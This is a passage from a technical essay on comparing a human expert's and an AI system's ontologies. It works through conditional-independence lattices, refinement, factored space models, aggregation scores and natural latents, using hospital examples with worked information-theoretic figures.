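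However, counting the statements on which two models differ can rank models in the wrong order. If the doctor accepts only dose ⟂ age and the AI accepts dose ⟂ (age, recovery), the doctor's model is contained in the AI's, but they differ on three of the six statements. If the AI instead accepts only dose ⟂ recovery | age, they differ on two, even though neither model contains the other. Taeb and colleagues count steps in the order of containment, which more sensibly puts the models one step apart in the first case and two in the second.

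Neither measure can replace the verdicts. In the second case, the verdict depends on whether the doctor denies dose ⟂ recovery, but the lists of accepted independences are the same either way, so any distance calculated from them is too.

Wahl and Runge also propose faster separation distances. For each pair of variables without a direct link in one graph, a program chooses one set of variables that separates them and checks whether it also separates them in the other graph. A fast version took 0.59 seconds on average for graphs with 1,000 variables. It can give very different results from counting mismatched links, and in random graphs of medium density the two measures were negatively correlated.

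A separation distance can mislead if the analyst calculates it in only one direction. A graph with a link between every pair has no separations to check, so its distance to any other graph is zero. Averaging both directions fixes this, because the average is zero only if the two graphs imply the same independences. But the method still needs graphs, and half of the models over three variables have no Bayesian network. If an analyst forces an agent's answers into a graph, *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) measures the resulting error as the share of accepted independences that the graph fails to show.

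Taeb, Bühlmann and Chandrasekaran (2023), in *Model Selection over Partially Ordered Sets*, try to limit errors while building the model. Their procedure starts with all variables independent and adds dependences one step at a time. One version repeatedly analyses random halves of the data and takes a step only if most of the halves support it. They prove a limit on the expected number of false discoveries. To find the real discoveries, they take the graph with the most links that still satisfies every independence in both the estimated and the true model. Any further links in the estimated graph are false discoveries.

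In the second case above, the AI's graph links dose to age and age to recovery. A graph that satisfies both agents' independences can link only age and recovery. If we treat the doctor's model as true, the AI's link between age and recovery is a real discovery and its link between dose and age is a false one. But the doctor may be wrong, in which case "false discovery" means only that the AI and the doctor disagree.

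The procedure also protects only against false discoveries. A model with no links contains none, so cautious settings produce too many independences. If an analyst built both agents' models this way from small samples, every variable could come out independent in both, and the comparison would show no difference. Taeb, Bühlmann and Chandrasekaran point out that the procedure can be reversed to start with every variable linked and require evidence for each independence. Running it in both directions would show which statements the data settle, and the analyst could record the rest as "no position".

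## Comparing models whose variables differ in level of detail

So far, the doctor and the AI system have used the same variables, but in practice they often won't. The doctor may record only whether a patient has an infection, while the AI system, trained on data from the same ward, distinguishes between no infection, a mild one and a severe one. Their lists of independences then contain different variables, so we can't place the lists in one lattice until we know how the variables relate.

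### Refinement is an independence statement

Let X be the program's variables and Y the doctor's. X refines Y if the value of X determines the value of Y, and Y is then a coarsening of X. Severity refines infection, because if you know how severe an infection is, you also know whether there is one. Adding a variable also produces a refinement, so the student in the collider experiment who assumed a hidden factor had a finer ontology than the AI.

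In the notation of conditional independence, X refines Y exactly when Y ⟂ Y | X. This means that Y is independent of itself given X, so once X is known, learning Y does not change the probabilities for Y. That happens only if X already determines Y. Guo and colleagues reach the same conclusion from conditional mutual information. I(Y; Y | X) equals H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, and this is zero exactly when Y is a function of X.

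The groups of variables in an independence statement can also overlap. If (a, b) ⟂ (a, c) | d, then d must determine a, and b must be independent of c given a and d. A single statement can therefore express both a refinement and an ordinary independence.

The elementary statements in earlier sections always concerned two different variables, so those lists leave out refinement, where one variable determines another. We can't infer refinement from the lists either. Suppose someone writes down one coin toss three times. Any two notes are independent given the third, and each note determines the others. If each note also includes its own random digit, the list of independences stays the same, but no note determines another.

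Determination is much easier to reason about than independence in general. Harremoës (2015), in *Lattices with non-Shannon Inequalities*, shows that it obeys three rules from Armstrong's theory of databases:

- A set of variables determines every part of itself.
- If X determines Y and Y determines Z, then X determines Z.
- If X determines Y, then X and W together determine Y and W together.

Armstrong proved that these rules are complete, whereas no finite set of rules is complete for conditional independence. The rules also produce a lattice whose members are the sets of variables that include everything they determine, ordered by inclusion. This lattice is different from the one that orders lists of independences, and two ontologies can be related in one way in the first lattice and in another way in the second.

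These comparisons don't require exact probabilities. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) describes a version of independence that depends only on which values are possible. X is "variation independent" of Y given Z if, once we know Z, learning Y never changes the set of values that X could take. A doctor who can say which combinations of symptoms occur, but not how often, could still say which symptoms are independent in this sense.

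### How much uncertainty to allow

Real variables rarely determine each other perfectly, so the analyst needs a tolerance here too. A natural 
measure of the error is H(Y | X), the uncertainty in bits that remains about Y once X is known. In the ward from the first section, where 40% of patients had an infection, the uncertainty about infection was 0.97 bits. Knowing whether a patient has a fever reduces it to 0.63 bits, and also knowing whether they have a cough reduces it to 0.57. A program that tracks only these two symptoms is therefore far from refining the doctor's ontology.

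If Y is a yes-or-no variable, the best guess of Y from X is wrong in at most H(Y | X)/2 of cases, so an H(Y | X) of 0.02 bits means an error rate of at most 1%. However, a guess that is wrong 1% of the time can leave up to 0.08 bits of uncertainty about Y.

When we combine refinements, their errors at most add. If X nearly determines Y and Y nearly determines Z, the uncertainty about Z given X is at most the uncertainty about Y given X plus the uncertainty about Z given Y. In some of the implications in the previous section, by contrast, a tiny error in the premises could allow a much larger one in the conclusion.

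The greater danger is that refinement is too easy to find. A complete patient record determines almost anything a doctor might compute from it, so a program that stores the record in its activations will "refine" the doctor's ontology even if it has no concept of infection. X should therefore include only variables that affect the program's output. The estimate of H(Y | X) has the same problem. If X takes a different value for each of 1,000 patients, then X determines everything in that sample, including the patients' birthdays, so the analyst should measure H(Y | X) on new patients. The map from X to Y should also be simple because, as we saw earlier, an analyst can find any concept in almost any network by using a complicated enough map.

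### Merging can destroy an independence or create one

Refinement compares the variables of two models, while containment compares the independences over the variables they share. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to mean that one model has more in it than the other. We can know that the program refines the doctor's ontology without knowing which of them has the longer list of independences.

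If the variable we condition on is unchanged, merging values of the compared variables never increases the dependence between them, because a function of a variable can't contain information that the variable lacks. For example, if temperature and cough are independent given severity, they stay independent given severity when we replace the exact temperature with "fever" or "no fever".

Merging values of the conditioning variable can make conditionally independent variables dependent. In this invented example, no infection, mild infection and severe infection are equally common, and a patient's chance of a fever is 10%, 50% or 90% respectively. At each level of severity, a cough is as likely as a fever, and the two symptoms are independent.

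| Patients | With fever | Of these, coughing | Without fever | Of these, coughing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No infection (100) | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Mild (100) | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Severe (100) | 90 | 81 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Mild or severe (200) | 140 | 106 (76%) | 60 | 34 (57%) |

In the last row, we merge the last two levels into "infected". Among infected patients, a fever now makes a cough more likely, because a feverish patient is more likely to have a severe infection. The two symptoms share about 0.025 bits of information among these patients and still share none among the uninfected third, so the average is about 0.017 bits.

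Suppose the doctor believes that fever ⟂ cough | infection, and the program's probabilities are those in the table. An analyst who matched the doctor's "infection" with the program's "severity" because both seem to be about infection would find the same statement on both lists and wrongly conclude that the two models agree. Under the program's probabilities, infected patients with a fever are more likely to cough than infected patients without one. Even after matching the variables correctly, the analyst would miss this disagreement, because the average dependence is below the tolerance of 0.02 bits that we used earlier.

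Merging values can also create an independence. Suppose that on a low dose, 30% of patients recover fully, 50% recover partly and 20% die, while on a high dose the figures are 50%, 30% and 20%. If half the patients receive each dose, the mutual information between dose and outcome is 0.036 bits. A doctor who records only whether patients survive will find that dose and survival are independent, because the dose affects only whether recovery is full or partial, and the doctor has merged those two outcomes. Merging values of the conditioning variable can have the same effect. Two independent fair coin flips become dependent once we condition on whether they match, but if we merge "match" and "no match" into a single value, they are independent again.

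In both hospital examples the program refines the doctor's ontology. With severity, merging shortens the list of independences, and with survival it lengthens it.

### The same information, divided differently

Two sets of variables can refine each other and still have different independences. Suppose half of all patients have an infection, and a test is right for 80% of infected patients and 80% of uninfected patients. Let X be 1 if the patient is infected and Y be 1 if the test is right. Their exclusive or, X xor Y, is 1 when X and Y differ, which happens exactly when the test is negative.

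A doctor might think in terms of the infection and the test result, while a program uses the infection and whether the test is right. Either pair of variables determines the other, because the infection and either of the remaining variables determine the third. But the program's variables are independent, while the doctor's share 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information, where 0.72 bits is the uncertainty about whether the test is right. In the first section's example of two coins, recoding one of the variables left the list of independences unchanged only because both coins were fair.

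The test result and whether the test is right form a third possible pair. They are also independent, since positive and negative results are each right 80% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the probabilities which pair to treat as basic.

To help find out which variables the doctor and the program each treat as basic, an analyst could ask both about a ward where infections are rarer. If 30% of patients there are infected and the test is still right for 80% of both groups, 38% of patients test positive, and only 63% of those results are right, compared with 90% of the negative ones. Correctness is still independent of infection, but no longer of the result. An agent that treated the result and its correctness as the basic pair would still believe that a positive test is right 80% of the time, which ignores the base rate.

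### Why ordinary causal graphs fail

Once we put fine and coarse variables into one model, some of them are exact functions of others, and causal graphs handle this badly. Suppose two wards admit patients independently of each other. A manager looks at the mean number of admissions and decides, partly by chance, how many extra nurses to call in. Two statements are true:

- Given the mean, the number of nurses is independent of the admissions to each ward.
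- Given the admissions to both wards, the number of nurses is independent of the mean, because the admissions already determine it.

No causal graph can represent exactly the independences in this example. In a causal graph, two variables are directly linked only if no other variables make them independent. The first statement therefore rules out a link between the nurses and either ward, and the second rules out a link between the nurses and the mean. The nurses would then have no links, as if the manager ignored admissions.

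Programs that infer graphs from data make the same mistake. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two functionally related components both influence an outcome. The PC algorithm, which removes a link whenever it finds an independence, removes every link to the outcome. For instance, if the data gave body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the algorithm would remove the links between infection and both readings. Treating the two readings as one variable fixes this, but the analyst must know in advance which variables belong together.

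### Factored space models

Factored space models avoid the problem by starting from independent basic variables called factors. Every other variable, fine or coarse, is a function of these. In the staffing example, the factors could be the admissions to each ward and a "chance" factor that covers everything else behind the manager's decision. The mean is a function of the two admissions factors, and the number of nurses is a function of all three factors.

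The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The mean's history, for example, contains both wards' admissions. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) defines the history of a variable given a condition as the smallest set of factors that meets two requirements. First, the factors in the set must determine the variable in the cases that satisfy the condition. Second, they must be variation independent of the remaining factors in those cases, meaning that any values they can take under the condition can occur together with any values the remaining factors can take.

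The infection test shows why the freedom requirement matters. If the factors are infection and correctness, a negative result means that either the patient is infected and the test is wrong, or the patient is uninfected and the test is right. The factors are then no longer free of each other, so the history of infection given a negative result must include correctness. Without the freedom requirement, we would ignore that the result is a collider and wrongly conclude that infection and correctness are still independent once we know it.

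Two variables are structurally independent given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories have no factor in common. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) proves that this condition is both sound and complete for finite models:

- Soundness: if the histories have no factor in common, the variables are independent given Z in every distribution that keeps the factors independent.
- Completeness: if the histories share a factor for some value of Z, at least one of these distributions makes the variables dependent given Z.

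We can now recover both statements about the nurses. Given the mean, only chance affects the number of nurses, so its history contains only the chance factor. The history of each ward's admissions contains both wards, because the two numbers must add up to the total fixed by the mean. The histories don't overlap, so the number of nurses is independent of the admissions. Given both wards' admissions, the mean can't vary, so its history is empty and doesn't overlap with that of the number of nurses, which is therefore independent of the mean.

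The mean's history given the admissions is empty, and an empty history doesn't overlap with itself, so mean ⟂ mean | admissions. This means that the admissions refine the mean. The same test on histories therefore covers both refinement and ordinary independence, so it suits comparisons between agents whose variables differ in detail.

The test also separates lasting independences from accidental ones. When half of the patients were infected, correctness was independent of infection and also of the test result. If infection and correctness are the factors, the result's history contains both, so it overlaps with the history of correctness. The independence between correctness and the result therefore held only because the infection rate was 50%.

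Any causal graph can be turned into a model of this kind. In Mayer's construction, structural independence matches d-separation, and one variable comes before another in the graph if its history is contained in the other's. We could therefore tell the direction of the arrows from the histories, which we often can't do from a list of independences. An older method, D-separation, adds exact functions to causal graphs, but Mayer points out that it doesn't specify which functions. Mayer also extends the theorem from finite models to ones with infinitely many factors and continuous variables such as temperature.

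To use any of this, the analyst has to identify each agent's factors. Separate subspaces in a network's activations, like those Shai and colleagues found, might suggest candidates. The analyst could ask a doctor which things could change while everything else stayed the same. But both methods only suggest factors, and Mayer says work on relaxing the assumptions of existing graph-discovery methods is in its early stages.

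### Scoring a coarse description

If we have the program's detailed variables and a rule for coarsening them, we can ask how much of the program's structure the rule preserves. Ninad and colleagues study this question for measurements that come in large groups. A climate scientist may want to know, for example, whether sea temperatures in the Pacific affect air pressure over the Atlantic. Temperature and pressure are each measured at many locations, and researchers often average each group of measurements before looking for causal links.

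They call a rule like this valid if the detailed variables and the coarse ones have exactly the same independences. It can fail in either of the two ways described above.

A coarse variable can hide a dependence. Suppose a drug raises one type of cholesterol and lowers another by the same amount. Total cholesterol is then independent of the drug, although the pair of measurements is not. Ninad and colleagues generalize this to a weighted sum of two variables in which the effects of a third variable cancel.

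A coarse variable can also fail to remove a dependence. In their other example, two independent quantities affect two outcomes, and the second quantity has twice the effect of the first on both. We can think of the quantities as the levels of two pollutants, and the outcomes as coughing and asthma. The outcomes are independent if we know the level of each pollutant, but not if we know only the total, because the same total is more harmful when it contains more of the second pollutant. If every quantity has a normal distribution and all the sources of variation are equally large, the outcomes have a correlation of 1/3 given the total, or about 0.085 bits of dependence. A weighted total that counted the second pollutant twice would remove this dependence.

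Checking validity directly would require the full list of independences over the detailed variables, and avoiding that list was the reason for coarsening them. Ninad and colleagues therefore propose scores that start from the coarse variables:

- The independence score is the share of independences found among the coarse variables that also hold for the detailed ones.
- The dependence score is the share of dependences found among the coarse variables that also hold for the detailed ones.
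- The joint score is the average of the two.

They prove that the joint score equals 1 exactly when the rule is valid. The proof assumes that every test is correct, that the analyst checks every dependence, and that a causal graph fits the coarse variables exactly. The last assumption is strong, since half of the possible models over three variables have no such graph. Checking every dependence is impractical because there are so many, so for each link in the coarse graph they check only the dependence with the strongest evidence.

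In simulations, a falling independence score was a useful warning that the program was missing true links. The researchers generated groups of variables whose effects on one another ranged from mostly positive to evenly split between positive and negative, then averaged each group. As the split became more even, more of the effects cancelled out, and the program found fewer of the true links. The independence score, which is computed without the true graph, fell at the same time.

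They also built a program, Adag, that adjusts the level of detail automatically. It summarises each group of measurements with a few weighted sums and adds more until the independence score reaches a target. They tested it on simulated climate data with three groups of 49 measurements each, recorded at 200 points in time. Using all the measurements, a standard method found 98% of the true links, but only 66% of the links it reported were real. With Adag and a target of 0.8, it found 97% of the true links, and 85% of the links it reported were real.

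So the coarser description produced a more accurate graph. Testing independence between large groups of measurements takes a lot of data, and with 200 points the summaries made the tests more reliable while losing little information. With larger samples in another simulation, using all the measurements worked better than Adag with a target of 0.7, and raising the target to 0.9 helped Adag find more of the true links. Weak tests also make the scores unreliable. If a test can't detect dependences in the detailed data, it will confirm almost any independence among the coarse variables, and the independence score will look better than it should.

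A valid rule also isn't enough to plan a treatment. Raising total cholesterol can increase or reduce the risk of heart disease, depending on which type increases. Ninad and colleagues argue that the total may still be enough to find out whether cholesterol affects heart disease at all. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires the stronger conditions of causal abstraction.

### When totals keep an independence

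Biologists face the same problem with "bulk" measurements of gene activity, which pool genetic material from many cells and so show each gene's total activity, not its activity in each cell. Suppose gene Y influences genes X and Z separately, so that X ⟂ Z | Y within each cell. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (Luo, Sun and Zhang, 2026) works out when this conditional independence also holds for the totals.

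Knowing the total for Y leaves some uncertainty about the individual cells. The totals for X and Z remain independent given the total for Y exactly when, across the cell values consistent with that total, the probability of each total for X has zero covariance with the probability of each total for Z. This means that differences in the cells that don't change the total for Y must not make the probabilities for X and Z vary together.

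The same calculation applies to the merged infection levels. An infected patient is equally likely to have a mild or a severe infection. The chance of a fever is 50% if the infection is mild and 90% if it is severe, which is 20 percentage points below or above the average of 70%. The chances of a cough are the same. The covariance is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the gap between the 53% of infected patients who have both symptoms and the 49% expected if the symptoms were independent. If a cough were equally common in mild and severe infections, the covariance would be zero, and the symptoms would remain independent among infected patients after the levels were merged.

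Taking totals preserves the conditional independence of X and Z given Y when the relationships are linear. If X and Z each equal a multiple of Y plus independent noise, the total for Y determines its contribution to the other two totals, however the activity is spread among the cells. This is no longer true if X and Z each equal Y² plus independent noise. Two cells with a total of 2 for Y could have activities of 1 and 1, which contribute 2 to each of the other totals, or 0 and 2, which contribute 4. Given that total for Y, a high total for X suggests an uneven split, which makes a high total for Z more likely.

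Luo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each of four cases, testing whether X and Z were independent given Y before and after aggregation. These are the rates at which the test gave the right answer:

| Relationship | Aggregation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 94% | 93% |
| Linear | Median | 96% | 26% |
| Non-linear | Mean | 85% | 40% |
| Non-linear | Median | 87% | 62% |

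The choice of summary matters, as does whether the relationship is linear. In the linear case, the mean preserved the independence almost perfectly, while the median usually destroyed it. In the non-linear case, the median did better than the mean, but both made the test much less accurate than it was before aggregation.

They then examined four bulk datasets and four single-cell datasets to see whether relationships between real genes are close to linear. Most pairs of genes scored low on both measures of linearity, and the single-cell data looked even less linear than the bulk data. The guarantee for linear relationships therefore seldom applies to real genes. An independence can still be preserved without linearity if the covariance is zero, but a biologist would need some other reason to expect that.

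Comparing a doctor with a program could run into the same difficulty if one uses variables for individual patients and the other uses ward averages. Their lists of conditional independences could differ even if they had the same beliefs about every patient.

### Two verdicts

A comparison of ontologies with different levels of detail should therefore include separate conclusions about information and structure. This procedure is part of the proposal, and nobody has yet tested it on a person and an AI system.

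For the information verdict, the analyst records both sides' variables for the same patients and estimates how much uncertainty each set leaves about the other.

| Does the program's X nearly determine the doctor's Y? | Does Y nearly determine X? | Verdict on information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | The program refines the doctor's ontology |
| No | Yes | The doctor refines the program's ontology |
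| No | No | Neither refines the other |

To reach a verdict on structure, the analyst needs a common set of variables. If the program's ontology refines the doctor's, the analyst writes each of the doctor's variables as a function of the program's. The analyst then uses the program's probabilities to find which independences hold among these translated variables, and compares them with the doctor's independences using the lattice verdicts from earlier. If the doctor's ontology is finer, the analyst reverses the roles. If neither refines the other, the analyst can compare only variables that can be computed from either model's variables.

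It is important to compare the doctor's list with the program's translated list, not its original one. The aggregation scores compare the program's original list with its translated list, so they measure how much structure is lost by describing the program's model in the doctor's terms, not whether the doctor agrees with the model. They also assume that each coarse variable summarises a separate group of detailed variables, which isn't true of a test result that depends on both infection and correctness.

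Here are the verdicts for three of the examples:

| Program's variables | Doctor's variables | Information | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, fever, cough | Infection, fever, cough | The program refines the doctor's ontology | In conflict, if the doctor accepts fever ⟂ cough given infection |
| Dose; full recovery, partial recovery or death | Dose; survival or death | The program refines the doctor's ontology | Equal, if the doctor accepts dose ⟂ survival |
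| Infection, whether the test is right | Infection, test result | Equal | Equal once translated, but with different basic variables |

The last row shows why "equal" sometimes needs a note. After translation, the doctor's model and the program's model give the same probabilities, and infection and the test result are dependent in both. But the program's model represents the test's accuracy separately from infection, while the doctor's has no variable for it. If the infection rate changed, the two models might be updated differently. The analyst should also record whether any of the doctor's variables mixes several of the program's and, if the program's factors are known, which of them appear in each variable's history.

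Even a translation that is almost always right may also be too inaccurate for the analyst to tell whether the doctor and the program agree about what depends on what. If a translated variable leaves some uncertainty about the doctor's own variable, the analyst can miss up to that much dependence between the doctor's variable and another one. For example, a translation of "infection" that is wrong for one patient in a hundred can leave 0.08 bits of uncertainty, four times our tolerance of 0.02 bits for independences.

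## When one side's hidden concepts can be expressed in the other's

So far, translating "infection" into a program's variables has required finding those variables and measuring how much uncertainty they leave about infection. Some concepts are guaranteed to have a translation, whatever variables the program uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove this for two agents who make the same predictions about some observables, if each agent's latents explain why those observables are related.

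Suppose every patient on a ward has a blood count and a chest scan. Here are invented figures for 100 patients:

| Blood count | Clear scan | Scarred scan | Patchy scan | Solid scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Very high | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The doctor and the program agree on these figures. The doctor explains them with one latent, infection, which the 40 patients in the bottom two rows have and the other 60 don't. We don't know what latents the program uses.

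A latent mediates between two observables if they are independent given the latent. Here, infection mediates between blood count and scan result. Three quarters of uninfected patients have a clear scan, whether their blood count is low or normal, and half of infected patients have a patchy scan, whether their count is raised or very high.

A latent is redundant if each observable alone is enough to determine it. Infection is also redundant, because the doctor can infer it from either the blood count or the scan alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that both mediates and is redundant a natural latent.

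Many useful concepts fail one of these conditions. In the ward from the first section, infection mediates between fever and cough, but knowing whether a patient has a fever leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty about infection, and knowing whether they have a cough leaves 0.85 bits.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

Suppose the program's latents mediate between blood count and scan. Among patients with the same values for these latents, blood count and scan are independent, so infection as read from the blood count is independent of infection as read from the scan, even though the two readings always agree.

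Let p be the share of the group with an infection. The readings are independent, so both show an infection in p² of cases. They also always agree, so both show an infection in p of cases. Therefore p = p², so p is either 0 or 1. Either everyone in the group has an infection or nobody does, so the program's latents determine infection. In the terms of the previous section, the program refines the doctor's ontology, at least for this concept.

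The argument also works for concepts with more than two values, since we can apply it to each value in turn. It requires only that the doctor's concept is redundant and that the program's latents mediate, so the doctor's concept doesn't have to explain the whole link between the observables.

### The guarantee and its converse

If the doctor's latent is natural, any other mediator contains at least as much information as it does. A natural latent also determines every redundant latent, by the same argument with the roles reversed. So if the doctor and the program each have a natural latent over the same two observables, each latent determines the other, and the information verdict is "equal".

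Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose the doctor has a latent that mediates, and wants it to be a function of the program's latents, whatever those are. The program might use the blood count itself as its latent. This is allowed because, once we know the blood count, learning it again tells us nothing more about the scan. The doctor's latent must then be a function of the blood count, and by the same reasoning a function of the scan, so it is redundant and therefore natural.

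The converse has to assume that the doctor's latent mediates. A latent that never changes is a function of everything, but it explains nothing.

Choosing the blood count as a latent also shows a weakness in the guarantee. A program that merely stores the blood count satisfies the theorem, since infection is a function of that count. The analyst still has to check whether the program uses infection in its predictions and how complicated the translation is, because the theorem doesn't constrain either.

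Redundancy limits how much the two sides can disagree. If infection is a function of the blood count, the probabilities that both sides already accept determine how it relates to the agreed observables. Once the analyst has translated infection, the doctor and the program can't disagree about any independence among infection, blood count and scan unless they make different predictions, which the analyst could test on the ward. They have more room to disagree about a latent that the observables only partly reveal.

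### How the errors add up

Real concepts are only approximately redundant. Let D be the doctor's latent, M the program's latents, and a and b the two observables. Then:

H(D | M) ≤ I(a; b | M) + H(D | a) + H(D | b)

The left side is the uncertainty about the doctor's concept once we know the program's latents. The first term on the right is the mediation error, which is the dependence between the observables that the program's latents don't explain. The other two terms are the redundancy errors.

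To derive the bound, suppose we know M and then learn a. The remaining uncertainty about D is at most H(D | a). The uncertainty that learning a removes is the information a shares with D given M. This is at most the information a shares with b given M, plus the uncertainty about D that remains once b is known.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Her concept is the majority in the first batch, and the other agent's latent is the bias. The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero.

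The first batch determines its own majority exactly. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority, mostly from coins with a bias close to one half. The general theorem's bound is twice the larger redundancy error, so it guarantees that the bias determines Carol's concept to within about 0.12 bits. Adding the two errors instead gives a bound of 0.058 bits, and the true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

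With fever and cough, however, the redundancy errors add up to 1.48 bits. The doctor started with only 0.97 bits of uncertainty about infection, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A program could explain the link between the symptoms perfectly without anything that corresponds closely to infection.

The bound can also show that an analyst has missed something. Suppose the blood count and the scan each leave 0.02 bits of uncertainty about infection, but the variables the analyst found inside the program leave 0.30 bits of uncertainty about it. Those variables must leave at least 0.26 bits of the link between the blood count and the scan unexplained. Either the program has other relevant variables or it doesn't explain the link through latents at all.

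### When two observables share a concept

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of one observable always equals some function of the other, and the observables are independent given that function's value. In the table above, the patients fall into two blocks, with zeros everywhere else, and the natural latent is which block a patient is in.

Temperature is an approximate example. Each small region of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of regions that are far enough apart are nearly independent once we know the temperature.

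Information theorists studied both conditions separately in the 1970s, as *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) explains. Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two people can extract with certainty when each sees only one of the variables. Their measure is the entropy of the largest variable that each person can calculate alone. Aaron Wyner instead looked for the mediator that carries the least information about the two variables while making them independent.

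The Gács–Körner measure is never larger than the mutual information, and Wyner's is never smaller. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. In the table above, each is 0.97 bits. Here are some other cases:

| Pair of variables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair bit and an exact copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
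| Two normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.12 |

The Gács–Körner measure depends only on which combinations of values are possible. If a single patient in our table had a raised blood count and a clear scan, that patient would link the two blocks, and the measure would fall from 0.97 bits to zero. *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* generalises the measure so that a neural network can estimate it from samples.

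Exact natural latents are therefore very rare in noisy data, and the useful question is how small the errors can be. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) defines the redundancy error slightly differently, as the information about the latent that one observable adds when we already know the other. This is never more than the redundancy error we used above. For any latent L and any two observables a and b, the two redundancy errors add up to:

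I(L; a, b) − I(a; b) + I(a; b | L)

A latent has a redundancy error if it carries more information than the observables share, or if it leaves some of their dependence unexplained. A perfect mediator leaves none unexplained, so its smallest possible total error is the gap between Wyner's common information and the mutual information. For the copy that is wrong 10% of the time, this gap is 0.34 bits.

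For two normal variables, this gap grows as their correlation increases. At a correlation of 0.9, the simplest perfect mediator has an error of 0.46 bits for each observable. The error approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, and drops to zero only when the variables are identical. Allowing some mediation error helps, but at a correlation of 0.9 every latent still has at least one error of 0.18 bits or more, compared with the 0.02-bit tolerance we used for independences.

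The same half-bit appears in one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a die of unknown bias. They treat the first 500 rolls and the next 500 as two observables and expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent. But a second run of the same length always halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias however long the runs are. The two runs give close estimates of the bias, but these always differ in their last few digits.

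These limits matter less for translating in one direction, because the doctor's concept then only needs to be redundant. Carol's majority isn't close to being natural, because it leaves much of the link between her two batches unexplained, but anyone who knows the bias can almost always work out the majority. Coarse concepts with few borderline cases should translate well even where no good natural latent exists.

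A related problem is whether we can replace a latent that contains randomness with one that the observables nearly determine. Steam on a mirror and goose pimples might both depend on the temperature without revealing it exactly. We would like a coarser concept, such as "cold", that each reveals. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 prize for a general proof that a good enough concept of this kind exists. Their proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, turned out to contain an invalid step, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

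### What the theorem assumes

Both agents must divide the data into the same observables. Suppose two thermometers always agree. If the observables are the two readings, the shared reading is a natural latent. If the observables are instead one thermometer's reading and whether the two agree, the second observable never changes, so there is no dependence to explain and an agent with no latents satisfies the mediation condition. The data are the same in both cases, but the theorem guarantees a translation only in the first.

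Each agent's latents must also explain all the dependence between the observables, but only under that agent's own model. Some programs have no separate latent that does this. For example, a program that predicts the scan directly from the blood count never uses a separate cause of both. We can count the blood count itself as the latent, but then the translation is just the doctor's usual way of reading a blood count, and we learn nothing about the program from it.

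A joint distribution over both agents' latents must exist too, because otherwise we can't ask whether one agent's latents determine the other's. In practice, the analyst can get one by giving the doctor and the program the same patients and recording both sets of latents. In theory, if the agents agree about the observables, we can always construct one by drawing a patient from the shared distribution, then drawing each agent's latents from that agent's own model given that patient. The bound above holds for any joint distribution that fits both models, since each term on its right-hand side involves only one agent's latents.

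The most problematic assumption is that both sides make equal predictions. It would be a strange coincidence if a program predicted exactly as well as a doctor, and people usually want the program because it predicts better. The theorem does not hold in general when predictions differ slightly. If it did, then wherever a very capable AI was only slightly better than people at predicting something, its latents would still have to determine any redundant human concept there.

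### Two agents who are 50 bits apart

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), a post by Wentworth, describes a communication channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the channel works and the output equals the input, while the other is almost certain that it's broken and the output is unrelated random bits. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

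The agent who trusts the channel has a million-bit natural latent, the message itself. For the agent who thinks the channel is broken, a latent with no information is natural, because there is almost no dependence to explain. Both latents have errors of only about a billionth of a bit. They differ by a million bits even though the divergence between the two agents' predictions, which measures the evidence needed to move from one to the other, is only about 50 bits.

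Readers of the post questioned whether this is a flaw. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how scientists model the whole brain, so perhaps a little evidence should sometimes change an agent's concepts completely. One reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate concepts for the working and broken channels, with a probability for each, instead of looking for one latent that covers both.

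As one partial repair, the post constructs another latent for each agent by resampling, or redrawing each observable from its distribution given the others. These latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents now agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the channel. A similar bound holds in general, though it gets worse as the number of observables grows.

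*A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) considers a mixture of several theories. If a latent stays natural when we change the weights on the theories, it is natural under each theory separately. Another version of natural latents uses the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities. In that version, the difference in bits between the agents' starting assumptions is added to the error.

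The counterexample seems less worrying than it first appears when the agents are a doctor and a program. In it, each agent is nearly certain of something the other considers almost impossible, and one message through the channel would settle the matter. An analyst who compares predictions before latents would notice such a disagreement if the test cases covered it. The risk lies in rare situations. The doctor and the program might agree about every patient so far but expect completely different things of a new disease, and average accuracy on the ward would hardly reveal this.

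### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that covers everything two observables share, but ontologies usually contain many concepts, some broad and some narrow. Condensation, a theory Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, deals with collections of latents.

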